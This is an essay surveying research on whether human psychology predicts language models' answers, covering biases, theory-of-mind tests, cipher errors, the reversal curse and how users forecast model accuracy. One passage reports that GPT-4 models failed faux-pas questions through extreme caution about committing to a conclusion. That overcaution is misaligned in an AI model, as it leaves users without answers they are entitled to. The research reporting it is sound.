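The change is partly because ChatGPT usually wrote out its working before answering. Telling text-davinci-003 to use algebra raised its correct answers from 5% to 28%, but also produced many new mistakes that few people would make, because its algebra was often bad. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when the experimenters told it to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, so the working can't explain the whole change. Model size probably doesn't explain it either, since OpenAI says ChatGPT-3.5 came from further training of text-davinci-003.

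The new models may have had more practice with these problems. After two solved examples of one type of problem, text-davinci-003's accuracy rose from 2% to 92%. Problems like the bat and ball required more examples, but 30 raised its accuracy from 0% to 78%. If ChatGPT's training included enough similar puzzles, it could have learned to answer them without learning to be careful in general. This explanation works less well for the questions with hidden errors, which vary much more.

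In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff and colleagues report that several studies have found human-like biases fading in this way. They suggest that tests designed to be difficult for people may no longer challenge the models, or that the tests have leaked into the training text. Developers also have more reason to remove mistakes, such as wrong sums, than harmless preferences. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 rated careful thought above gut feeling, as people do, and their average ratings differed from people's by only 0.62 and 0.44 points on an 11-point scale. Human-like answers may therefore be more likely when a question has no clearly correct answer.

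Models from the same period can also differ. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* gave seven models tests from Kahneman, Tversky and others, and found that their responses to the same prompts varied widely.

### Effects normally measured with reaction times

Many findings in psychology concern how quickly people answer rather than what they say. A language model's response time depends on the length of the text, so it reveals nothing about difficulty. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, measured confidence instead, by taking the probability of the correct answer as a share of the total for "yes" and "no". If text-davinci-003 gave "yes" 60% and "no" 20%, with the rest going to other words, its confidence in "yes" would be 75%. They found four human effects out of five, though most of these came with exceptions:

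- Priming: people recognise a word faster after a related one. GPT-3's confidence that a spaced-out string of four letters could form a word rose from 56% after an unrelated word to 76% after a related one.
- Distance: people find it easier to compare things that differ a lot in size. GPT-3 was more confident about animals and numbers that were further apart.
- Left and right: people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and large ones with the right. GPT-3 had to write "left" or "right", and in one version its confidence was 89% when the instructions matched this habit and 45% when they reversed it.
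- Size congruity: people are slower when the name of a small animal appears in large letters. GPT-3's confidence also fell when the smaller animal's name was in capitals.

Priming disappeared when the related word came at the start of the prompt with nothing to introduce it. The distance effect didn't appear for letters of the alphabet, and it was reversed for months of the year, with GPT-3 more confident about neighbouring months. Capital letters had the opposite effect on numbers in one of two wordings. Someone who knew the human results could have predicted much of what Shaki and colleagues found, but not which versions would be exceptions.

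The effect that Shaki and colleagues did not find in GPT-3 was anchoring, in which people's estimates tend to drift towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. GPT-3 could already answer the usual questions, such as how many countries there are in Africa, so the researchers had it estimate the length of strings of 40 to 60 symbols. A line of code before each string set an unrelated variable to a small or a large number. The average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. This is only weak evidence that GPT-3 had no such bias, because the task is quite unlike asking a person whether Africa has more or fewer than 65 countries, and an earlier study had reported anchoring in a language model.

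Shaki and colleagues also ask whether GPT-3 imitates these effects or has reinvented them. Its training text may well have included articles about them, but it seems unlikely that GPT-3 learned to assign higher probabilities to related words from text saying that people respond to them faster. Ordinary writing doesn't obviously contain the effects either. People probably compare neighbouring numbers more often than distant ones, so word frequencies should make neighbouring numbers easier to compare. Perhaps GPT-3 has something like a mental number line, which is one way psychologists explain the effect in people.

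GPT-3's association of small numbers with the left is even odder. Psychologists have attributed this association in people to reading direction or to differences between the two halves of the brain, and GPT-3 has neither. Another theory is that people associate both "left" and "small" with "bad", which a model could learn from text. If that theory is right, the similarity between GPT-3 and people comes from human language, not from a shared kind of brain.

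Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, studied priming with a GPT-3 model that converts a word into a list of 1,536 numbers instead of writing text. The similarity of two lists can range from −1 to 1. It was 0.35 for "lime" and "lemon" and −0.03 for "tourist" and "lemon". They compared the similarity scores of 6,646 word pairs with the reaction times of 768 students.

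Both the model and the students linked closely associated words most strongly, then loosely associated words, then unrelated ones. But the model gave more weight to meaning than the students did. It rated "introvert" and "extrovert" as extremely close, while the students showed unusually little priming between them. Pairs that form a phrase, such as "mountain" and "top", had a stronger effect on the students. This is surprising, because one might expect a system that learned from text to rely more than people do on which words appear together.

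The comparison is imperfect, however, because reaction times also reflect tiredness, inattention and guesses about what is coming next. In addition, a list of numbers for "mountain" is not a prediction of the next word, so the result is weak evidence of what GPT-3 would write after it. Digutsch and Kosinski considered using next-word probabilities but found them too sensitive to the format, since even a comma between "car" and "race" changed the result.

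### Simulated participants

All these experiments treat the model as one participant. But GPT-3 can write in the voices of many different people, and Binz and Schulz wondered whether to count it as one participant or many. The choice matters. Shaki and colleagues mention a study by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, who tried to reproduce fourteen human experiments with GPT-3 and managed only a few. In six of the fourteen, it gave almost the same answer every time, which no group of people would do.

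In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had GPT-3 models describe what named people did. In the ultimatum game, one player decides how to split $10, and the other can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. In a typical prompt, Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang $4, and the text stops just before she decides. Aher and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of names. With text-davinci-002, the simulated players nearly always accepted half or more and rarely accepted a dollar or less, much as people do. With the smallest model, they accepted fair and unfair offers equally often.

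The names also affected acceptance rates. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man only about 20% of the time. Only some human experiments have found differences in this direction, so the model may have exaggerated a stereotype.

Aher and colleagues also simulated Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which are fake but which the participant believes are real. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. With so few people, this ten-point gap could easily be chance. An ordinary reader imagining the participants' feelings would probably have predicted much less obedience, while someone who knew Milgram's results would have predicted the simulation well. The training text almost certainly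 described those results too, so Aher and colleagues also wrote a new obedience scenario.

In the last experiment by Aher and colleagues, the simulated people became less like real people as the models improved. The researchers asked them to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's answers vary widely, but with text-davinci-003, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, including 660 degrees for aluminium. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had the same problem. Asked for a story about a five-year-old girl who wonders how far away the moon is, GPT-4 wrote that she divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and found that the drive would take 166 days.

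They suspect that training models to be truthful caused this, since earlier models didn't do it. If so, the assistant's habits carry over to the characters it writes. A reader who imagines an ordinary five-year-old will predict the wishes of a five-year-old character quite well, but her arithmetic very badly.

A simulation can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. *Davinci the Dualist* tested whether GPT-3 shares the common intuition that thoughts are less likely than other traits to show up in the brain. Both GPT-3 and 20 people gave lower ratings to thoughts, but the difference was 0.25 for the people and only 0.04 for GPT-3.

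Matching a particular person is harder than matching an average, and it needs a different standard because people don't always give the same answer twice. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans, had them answer the same questions again two weeks later, and judged each simulation against that person's own consistency. If Ana gives the same answer both times on 80% of the questions, a simulation that matches her on 72% does 90% as well as she does.

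### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Developers can also train a model to behave like experimental participants. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature in 2025, Binz, Schulz and many colleagues described Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that they had fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on, and in nearly every experiment it was more accurate than the mathematical models psychologists had designed. It also predicted choices in some experiments with new cover stories or altered tasks.

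Centaur is a model that predicts people's behaviour, which reverses the usual question. But if it behaves like a participant in an experiment, people should be able to predict it as they would predict a participant. Its critics doubt that this would work outside the kinds of experiment it was trained on. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave it a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. Centaur could repeat as many as 256, which nobody would have predicted by treating it as a typical volunteer.

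Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some of the tasks, and Centaur still predicted people's choices well on some of them. A person who hadn't been told the rules would have to guess, so Centaur was presumably using patterns in the earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Those patterns may predict the next choice well in a familiar experiment, but they would be a poor guide if participants were instructed to do the opposite.

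### Recall, wording and hidden shortcuts

Researchers have tried to avoid the problem of published tests by writing new ones, but parts of these tests are still familiar. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote a new problem about bats but based it on the well-known puzzle about something that doubles every day, and they accept that some models may have seen enough similar problems to answer from memory. Binz and Schulz used new, random gambles, but the pairs they used to look for biases had Kahneman and Tversky's original figures. The story about the magic carpet also came from a published study, although the sequence of choices was different each time.

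Familiarity with a test can also make a model either more or less likely to answer correctly. A textbook page on the bat-and-ball problem gives both the mistake and the correct answer, so a model that has learned the page might reproduce either. A forecaster who knows only that a test is famous can't tell which to expect, but she can reasonably expect the model to behave differently on an unfamiliar version, as GPT-3 did with the reordered cards and with altered stories about people's false beliefs.

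A model can also give the same answer as a person without reaching it the same way. GPT-3 curie answered 15% of Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski's problems correctly, nearly all of them variations on a puzzle about machines. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, then 100 machines need five minutes to make 100. A person who says "five minutes" has usually seen through the trick, but the small models tended to repeat whichever number appeared most often in the prompt, which happened to be the correct answer to these problems. Curie's success on them did not carry over to the other problems, almost all of which it got wrong.

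Sometimes even the experimenters can't tell how a model learned to respond as people do. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT judges people's character from their faces much as people do. It suggests that the model probably learned this from written descriptions by people who had the bias, but doesn't rule out that it learned from labelled photographs. If it did, its judgements might match people's only for faces that resemble those in its training data.

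Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, a letter to the journal that had published Binz and Schulz's article, called for this kind of research to extend beyond human biases. Experimenters who test only for the mistakes people make may miss other mistakes that a model makes. The question about the black cab did not come from a list of known human biases, and Binz and Schulz found GPT-3's answer to it only because they kept asking questions after the model had solved the original problem.

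## Altered tests and errors people do not make

The question about the black cab is an altered test, in which the experimenter changes a detail that the answer depends on. Someone who follows the meaning will give a new answer, but a model that relies on resemblance to its training text may repeat the old one, because the new version still looks much like the original.

The riddle of the Sphinx asks what goes on four legs in the morning, two at noon and three in the evening. The answer is a human being, who crawls, then walks, then leans on a stick. If someone changes all three numbers to four, most people will say a dog or a table, but a model may still say a human being. As with the story of Tom, who hoped to fail his driving test, only the altered version separates a forecaster who thinks about how a person would understand the question from one who just remembers the famous answer.

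A wrong answer to an altered question doesn't show that a model is unlike people, since many people also fail to notice when a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah. The experimenter needs to know how people answer the same altered question. Making a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new name, also helps to check whether any change at all confuses the model.

### Kosinski's scores under stricter rules

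The best-known altered tests of GPT-3 involve false beliefs. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to find out whether a child can keep track of what another person thinks, an ability they call theory of mind. In one story, a bag of popcorn has a label that says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside it and reads the label, so she should expect chocolate. When the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 completed a sentence about what Sam sees on opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. For a sentence about what she believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

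We can predict a model's continuation by thinking about what Sam believes only if the continuation depends on her beliefs. The answers about the popcorn suggest that it does.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 tasks of this kind. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (March 2023) reported that text-davinci-003 solved 90% of them, performing like a seven-year-old child. An August revision, *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), gave much lower scores for the GPT-3 models, and the scores fell again before the work appeared in a journal as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024).

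| Model | March 2023 | August 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 35% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 90% | 75% |

The oldest model in the series, davinci-001, fell from 40% to 10% between March and August.

The scores fell because the test became harder. In another of the stories, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and while he is away Mark moves it to a box. The correct prediction is that John will look in the basket. Kosinski added three versions in which John's belief is true: he watches Mark move the cat, Mark phones to tell him, or Mark plays with the cat and puts it back. Each of the four versions has a copy with the basket and the box swapped. A model has to complete two sentences about each of the eight stories, one about where the cat is and one about what John will do, and it solves the task only if all 16 are right.

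These additions expose a model that always attributes a false belief to the main character. Such a model would complete ten of the 16 sentences correctly, the eight about where the cat is and the two about John's false belief. It would complete every sentence in the false-belief stories correctly but solve none of the new tasks.

Rewriting the stories, as reviewers had recommended, lowered text-davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and adding true-belief versions lowered it to 20%. Kosinski takes the second drop as a sign that older models may have relied partly on superficial patterns, but scattered mistakes could also have caused it. If the 60% required four correct sentences per task, a model that got each sentence right 88% of the time would have reached it. With 16 sentences per task, the same accuracy would produce a score of only about 13%. We can't tell from the totals whether text-davinci-003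 ignored what John knew or made occasional mistakes. A forecaster who thought about John's beliefs could have been right about most of the individual sentences, so the totals may make the model look less predictable than it was.

GPT-4 did much better, solving 90% of the tasks about containers with unexpected contents but only 60% of those about moved objects. In the task where Mark phoned John about the cat, GPT-4 gave "box" a probability of 100%.

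*Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson, 2023) reports that Marcus and Davis suggested the models might have memorised the answers from articles about such tests. Kosinski had written new stories to prevent this, and he argues that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a remembered answer to the true-belief versions. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that his controls exclude only simple shortcuts. They want experimenters to rule out associative learning as well, as researchers try to do with animals.

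### Ullman's altered stories

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had responded to Kosinski's first version within weeks, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He wrote four altered versions of the story about Sam and four of the story about John, and gave them to text-davinci-003. For every version, the model's most probable answer to the question about belief was still the one that fitted the original story.

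| Change to the story | What the character should believe | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | It contains popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | She has no reason to expect chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | It contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | It contains popcorn | 87% |
| John's cat is in a transparent container | The cat is in the new place | 94% |
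| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | The cat is in the new place | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The cat is in the new place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the new place | 99% |

A forecaster would have predicted all eight answers correctly by remembering the original stories, and none by thinking about what Sam, John and Mark knew. But Ullman was looking for changes that would cause failures and doesn't describe every case he tried, so the table doesn't show how often text-davinci-003 went wrong on altered stories in general.

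Kosinski made this objection, pointing out that Ullman used only two of his 40 tasks. He compares the tasks a model fails to white swans and those it solves to black ones. Finding a few white swans doesn't show that there are no black ones, or what proportion of swans are white. Ullman had anticipated something like this with the example of a machine that answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. He argues that giving it 99% for multiplication would be a mistake, because the one failure suggests that it has memorised a table and never learned to multiply. That seems right about what the model has learned, but a forecaster also needs to know how often people will ask it the harder kind of question.

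Some of the results are less clear than the table suggests. Ullman also had the model fill in what Sam loves eating, in a sentence that says Sam is delighted to have found the bag. With the transparent bag, the model correctly preferred "popcorn" to "chocolate", by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported the opposite, apparently because his prompt contained an extra space before one sentence. With that space, the model preferred "chocolate" by 53% to 39%, a reversal nobody would predict from Sam's state of mind.

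The story with the phone call is also slightly inconsistent. Mark tells John that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him, but the last sentence says that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful person might hesitate over that, and Ullman reports no human answers for comparison.

One explanation for the failures is that they come from wrong inferences about transparency and have little to do with reasoning about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story about the transparent container one piece at a time. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that spelling out such consequences removes many of the errors. Kosinski compares these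 failures to those of some poor children who failed an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was.

The bag's transparency can't explain the model's errors in the other altered stories. In one, Sam knows what is in the bag because she filled it herself. Ullman noticed that the model was especially likely to go wrong when Sam read the label at the end of the story, so it may have relied too much on the last thing she read. Someone who knew this could predict the failures fairly well without deciding whether the model has a theory of mind.

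Ullman refused to publish a method for generating more alterations, because developers could then train a model on enough of them to pass the tests, and nobody would know what it had learned. He admits in a footnote that his paper probably causes the same problem. The transparent bag is now a well-known example, so a 2026 model that answers it correctly may just be repeating an answer that has since become familiar.

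### GPT-3 and people on the same new stories

A fairer estimate of how often GPT-3 follows a character's beliefs requires stories that weren't chosen because GPT-3 fails on them. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote twelve stories, with 16 versions of each, for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* In one story, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket, either while Sean watches or while he is in the kitchen. The researchers mentioned each place equally often and varied which came first and last, so GPT-3 couldn't succeed just by picking the place mentioned last.

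The main model tested, text-davinci-002, gave the correct place a higher probability than the wrong one in 74.5% of cases. Always giving the classic false-belief answer would have been correct only half the time, so the model was responding to whether Sean had seen the move. Someone who predicted its answers from what Sean knew would have been right about three times out of four.

People were correct 82.7% of the time, but this figure depends heavily on whom the researchers counted. They paid 1,156 people to take part online but kept only 613, mostly because the others couldn't say where the object had started or ended up. Counting everyone would have lowered the human score to 55.8%, well below GPT-3. Trott and colleagues blame inattention and possibly bots, which is plausible, since most of the wrong answers to the checking questions named neither place. Attentive readers probably do better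 than text-davinci-002.

The researchers also compared versions of GPT-3 by their single most probable next word. On this measure, text-davinci-002 got 73.4% right, and the original davinci, which was trained only to predict text, got 60.4%. The smallest models did no better than chance. So text prediction alone seems to have made GPT-3 somewhat sensitive to what characters know, and the newer, instruction-tuned model was considerably more sensitive.

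GPT-3's answers also depended on wording. After "Sean thinks the book is in the", it favoured the place where Sean had left the book, and after "Sean goes to get the book from the", it favoured the place where the book actually was. This may come from ordinary writing, where saying that someone "thinks" something often hints that they are wrong. A prediction based only on what Sean had seen would have missed this effect.

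Later assistants caught up with people on standard tests. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared them with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 models were at least as good as people at identifying false beliefs, hints and misdirection. The models did worse than people at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. The researchers attributed this to extreme caution about committing to a conclusion rather than a failure to work out what the speaker knew. If they are right, a user could have predicted this error better from knowing that assistants tend to be cautious than from thinking about tactless people.

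Success on one form of a test still doesn't guarantee success on another. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a version of the test that asks what one character thinks another believes. Large models such as GPT-4 passed the original but sometimes failed when researchers reworded it. Trott and colleagues recommend testing many situations that have only their meaning in common. For example, a character might have her eyes closed, stand behind a wall or look the other way. If a model treats all of these as cases of not seeing, it is less likely to be matching phrases.

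### Predicting a model from its training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by the linguist Tom McCoy and colleagues, suggests predicting a model's behaviour from the problem it was trained to solve instead of from human psychology. Since that problem is to predict text, the model should do better when the task, the input text and the correct answer are all common in writing. This should hold even for tasks whose correct answer does not depend on how common these are.

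Their main example is a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". People on internet forums often use this shift to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, so it appears much more often in training text than a shift of 12. A person who can count back 13 letters can count back 12 just as easily, but McCoy and colleagues expected a language model to do worse on the rarer shift.

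A rare answer is harder because the model combines two kinds of evidence, how well an answer fits the input and how likely it is to appear in text at all. By Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a coded message says "he stroked the cot". A model that decoded perfectly would give every other word a probability of zero, however odd the sentence was. But suppose its decoding is imperfect and favours "cot" over "cat" by only ten to one, while "cat" is a hundred times more common than "cot" after "he stroked the". The odds are then ten to one in favour of "cat", so the model will probably get the message wrong. If the message had said "cat", the decoding and the word frequencies would both have favoured the right answer.

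The results fitted this prediction. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was probable text, but only 13% when it was improbable. McCoy and colleagues tested five models on eleven tasks and found the expected effects of probability. People in a hurry also guess from context, but someone who decodes a message letter by letter shouldn't be four times as likely to get a probable sentence right as an improbable one.

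Writing out the steps helps, but it doesn't remove the effect. The Decoder describes research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decoded ciphers step by step. Their accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was, what they had learned in training and how many steps they had to take. The effect of the number of steps is easy to understand in human terms, since anyone who has to count back further has more chances to make a mistake.

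McCoy and colleagues then tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model further trained to reason at length before answering. It often did better than earlier models, but on all four tasks in one comparison, including ciphers and Pig Latin, it was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. Reasoning models have since improved a great deal, so the effect may now be smaller or appear only on harder problems.

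The same approach explains Ullman's results reasonably well. A story about a misleading label usually leads to a false belief, so "chocolate" is a probable answer, and the transparent bag may be too weak a clue to overcome this. But the approach doesn't let us work out how weak the clue has to be. Similarly, it predicts that GPT-4 will do worse on improbable sentences, but it couldn't have predicted the figure of 13%.

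### Letters, decimals and reversed facts

Some of the mistakes that made language models look least human involve very simple tasks, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that the model never receives the letters. As Chang and Bergen describe, each token becomes a list of numbers before the network processes it. "Strawberry" might arrive as two or three such lists, none of them divided into letters. The model has to learn the spelling of each token indirectly, for example from text in which somebody spells the word out. If this explanation is right, a model should do better when the user puts hyphens between the letters, because each letter will then usually get its own token.

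Some models have also said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A popular explanation is that they have seen these figures used to number software versions and sections of reports, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. Schoolchildren make the same mistake because 11 is greater than 9. The mistake is odd in these models because they could solve difficult mathematical problems, and no teacher would expect it from a pupil who can do calculus.

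Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, still list both mistakes among those that language models sometimes make, though they don't say which models make them or how often. An unusual word or a new pair of decimals would test this better than the famous examples, whose answers a model may remember. A model that can write and run a short program can also get the right count without knowing how the word is spelled.

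The third mistake is failing to reverse a learned fact. Researchers who trained models on invented facts named this the reversal curse in 2023. Suppose the training text often says that Ilse Brandt designed the Harrow Street bridge, always in that order. The model may then correctly say what Brandt designed but be unable to say who designed the bridge. Training adjusts the probability of later words given earlier ones, so it makes the bridge more likely after her name without necessarily making her name more likely after the bridge. People also have some trouble reversing what they have learned, such as when they recite the alphabet backwards or translate foreign words they have practised in only one direction. But anyone who remembers that Brandt designed the bridge can normally say who designed it.

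The reversal failure affects facts a model learned in training. If the user's message says that Brandt designed the bridge, the model can usually answer both who designed the bridge and what Brandt designed, because the sentence is in its context. The explanation doesn't depend on the size of the model, so 2026 models will probably still make this mistake with obscure facts that their training text gives in only one order, though this is inferred from the mechanism and hasn't been measured. The mistake would be hard to notice in ordinary use, because writers state well-known facts in both orders and an assistant that can search the web may find the designer there.

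### A different kind of mind or a badly played character

These mistakes may mean that a language model has a different kind of mind from ours. In people, some abilities go together, such as doing calculus and comparing decimals, but a model can have one without the other. Chang and Bergen suggest that many weaknesses of language models come from applying a pattern in text too widely or too narrowly. Treating 9.11 as a version number would be applying a pattern too widely, and the reversal failure would be applying one too narrowly. If models do have a different kind of mind, people will keep being surprised by them, because people base their expectations about which abilities go together on other people.

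Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, interpret such errors differently. They think the assistant is a human-like character that the model sometimes plays badly because its own abilities are limited. They compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the real boiling point. Neither would be a reason to doubt that the author is trying to write a believable person, but choosing the number to send readers a secret message would be. Marks and colleagues think only an error of that last kind would count against their view, and that miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is more like an error caused by the author's ignorance.

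"Limited ability" can be used to excuse any strange answer, as can "it was playing another character". Anyone who explains errors this way should say in advance which ability is missing and what will happen when the user makes up for it. If the model only lacks information about a word's letters, spelling the word out should lead to a correct count. The research on transparent containers is encouraging because many of the errors disappeared once the story was explicit about what Sam could see. If a model still answered "chocolate" when told that Sam could see the popcorn and knew what it was, a lack of knowledge about transparent plastic would be a poor explanation.

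A more demanding test would look for mistakes about things the model demonstrably knows. Suppose the model counts the letters in a word correctly when it writes a story about a teacher, but always gives a wrong number when it answers the same question as the assistant. The experimenter would have to ask whether any plausible character would answer that way. A sarcastic or careless character might, but would probably be sarcastic or careless about other things too. If the error kept recurring and fitted no plausible character, that would be evidence that something other than a human-like character was producing the answers.

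Marks and colleagues describe a case that comes close. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it wrote in its reasoning that this was correct, told the user it was incorrect, then immediately apologised and said it was true. The model clearly had the right answer from the start. Their best guess is that it predicts that the assistant will say "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions, but also that the assistant will be knowledgeable. They compare the model to an actor given contradictory directions.

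This explanation is possible, but it was proposed after the result was known, and a person who habitually suspects trick questions would be unlikely to answer this way after checking the sum. It can be tested, though. If it is right, Haiku should also wrongly say "No" to other true sums, and should stop contradicting itself when the user just asks what 3 + 5 is. If it contradicted itself just as often then, the supposed expectation about yes-or-no questions would not explain the contradiction.

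Even if Marks and colleagues are right, human psychology predicts only part of an assistant's behaviour. They expect its intentions to be human-like, but what it manages to do depends on the model. Someone who asks it to count the letters in an unusual word can predict from experience of helpful people that it will try to give the right number and apologise if corrected, but they need to know something about tokens to predict that the number will be wrong.

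## Forecasting a model's next answer

Most users know nothing about tokens. They guess what a model can do from the answers they have seen, as people do with one another, and use that guess to decide what to ask. If a friend is fussy about other people's grammar, you might assume she also writes well, even if you have never read her writing. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* uses a similar example to describe a study of whether such guesses work for language models.

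### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed these people how the model had done on a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered logic puzzles and subjects such as chemistry, law and moral philosophy. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements without naming any particular model.

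For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates didn't change. For example, few people think that knowing about a television sitcom has much to do with arithmetic. But the changes that did occur were consistent enough to predict. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT rated the first as more likely to do so about 81% of the time.

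BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from its successes. On average, the predicted chance of a change of mind was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Someone who sees a model get a simple question about colours wrong will probably also lose some confidence in its answers about chemistry, but seeing it get the same question right makes little difference.

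Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found a similar habit in laboratory experiments, where people treated failure on a task that humans find easy, or success on one that humans find hard, as strong evidence of how good an AI system was overall. Dreyfuss and Raux also found signs of this in a field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks labelled "easy" than on those labelled "difficult" or "impossible". Similarly, people seem to use their own eyesight as a guide to what an image-recognition system can see, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025).

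This reasoning works well for people, whose abilities tend to go together, but not for language models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be closely correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

Vafa and colleagues give examples of this going wrong. People who saw a correct answer to a question about consumer spending became more confident that the model could solve a sum with brackets and negative numbers. Meta's Llama-2 70B answered the consumer spending question correctly but got the sum wrong. It also correctly answered a question about players swapping positions in a football team, then failed on an almost identical question about the same swaps.

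To test whether people predict other people's answers better than they predict language models' answers, Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller study with high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Some of the answers came from humans and some from language models, and the participants didn't know which were which. The more confident they were that a human would get the next question right, the more often the human did. For the language models, the relationship between confidence and success was less clear. The comparison is direct, but only 15 people supplied the human answers, and we can't conclude much about other kinds of question from these two.

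### Why a better model can do worse

If people misjudge where a model will succeed, they may give it the wrong tasks. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and a more capable one that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus.

Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. She sees that the first model is very bad at calculus, so she gives it only the arithmetic and gets ten correct answers. When she sees the second model solve a problem in multivariable calculus, she assumes it can do the easier kind as well and gives it all 30 questions. It gets ten wrong, so if she is designing a bridge, where errors can be dangerous, she would have been better off with the weaker model.

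Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe about each one. They scored how well those beliefs matched the model's actual answers, for users with different attitudes to risk. For a user who will rely on a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca had the worst, at 0.466. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, Alpaca had the best score, at 0.392, and GPT-4 had the worst, at 0.379.

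The reversal is real but small. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly reflects how doubtful people were about the questions the model got wrong. On those questions, people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of success, with GPT-4 only a point or two higher than Alpaca. The score also doesn't account for how many questions each model got wrong, and GPT-4 got fewer wrong, so the reversal doesn't show that a cautious user should prefer Alpaca. It does suggest that people have little idea which questions GPT-4 still gets wrong, probably because the answers they generalise from are mostly right.

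### Mistakes on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether people can rely on a model for anything they find easy. They studied 32 models, from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4. The questions covered addition, anagrams, cities, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. The researchers rated each question by the percentage of people they expected to fail it, and asked it in 15 wordings.

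In almost every case, the harder a question was for people, the less likely the models were to get it right. A forecaster who asked "would I find this hard?" would therefore have done better than chance. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, however low. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it was nearly perfect on the easier science questions.

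Zhou and colleagues point out that early models were very predictable at arithmetic, because they failed at sums like 20 + 183 and nobody used them for addition. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, so people began to trust them, and were then baffled when a model got "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but "3913 + 92 =" right.

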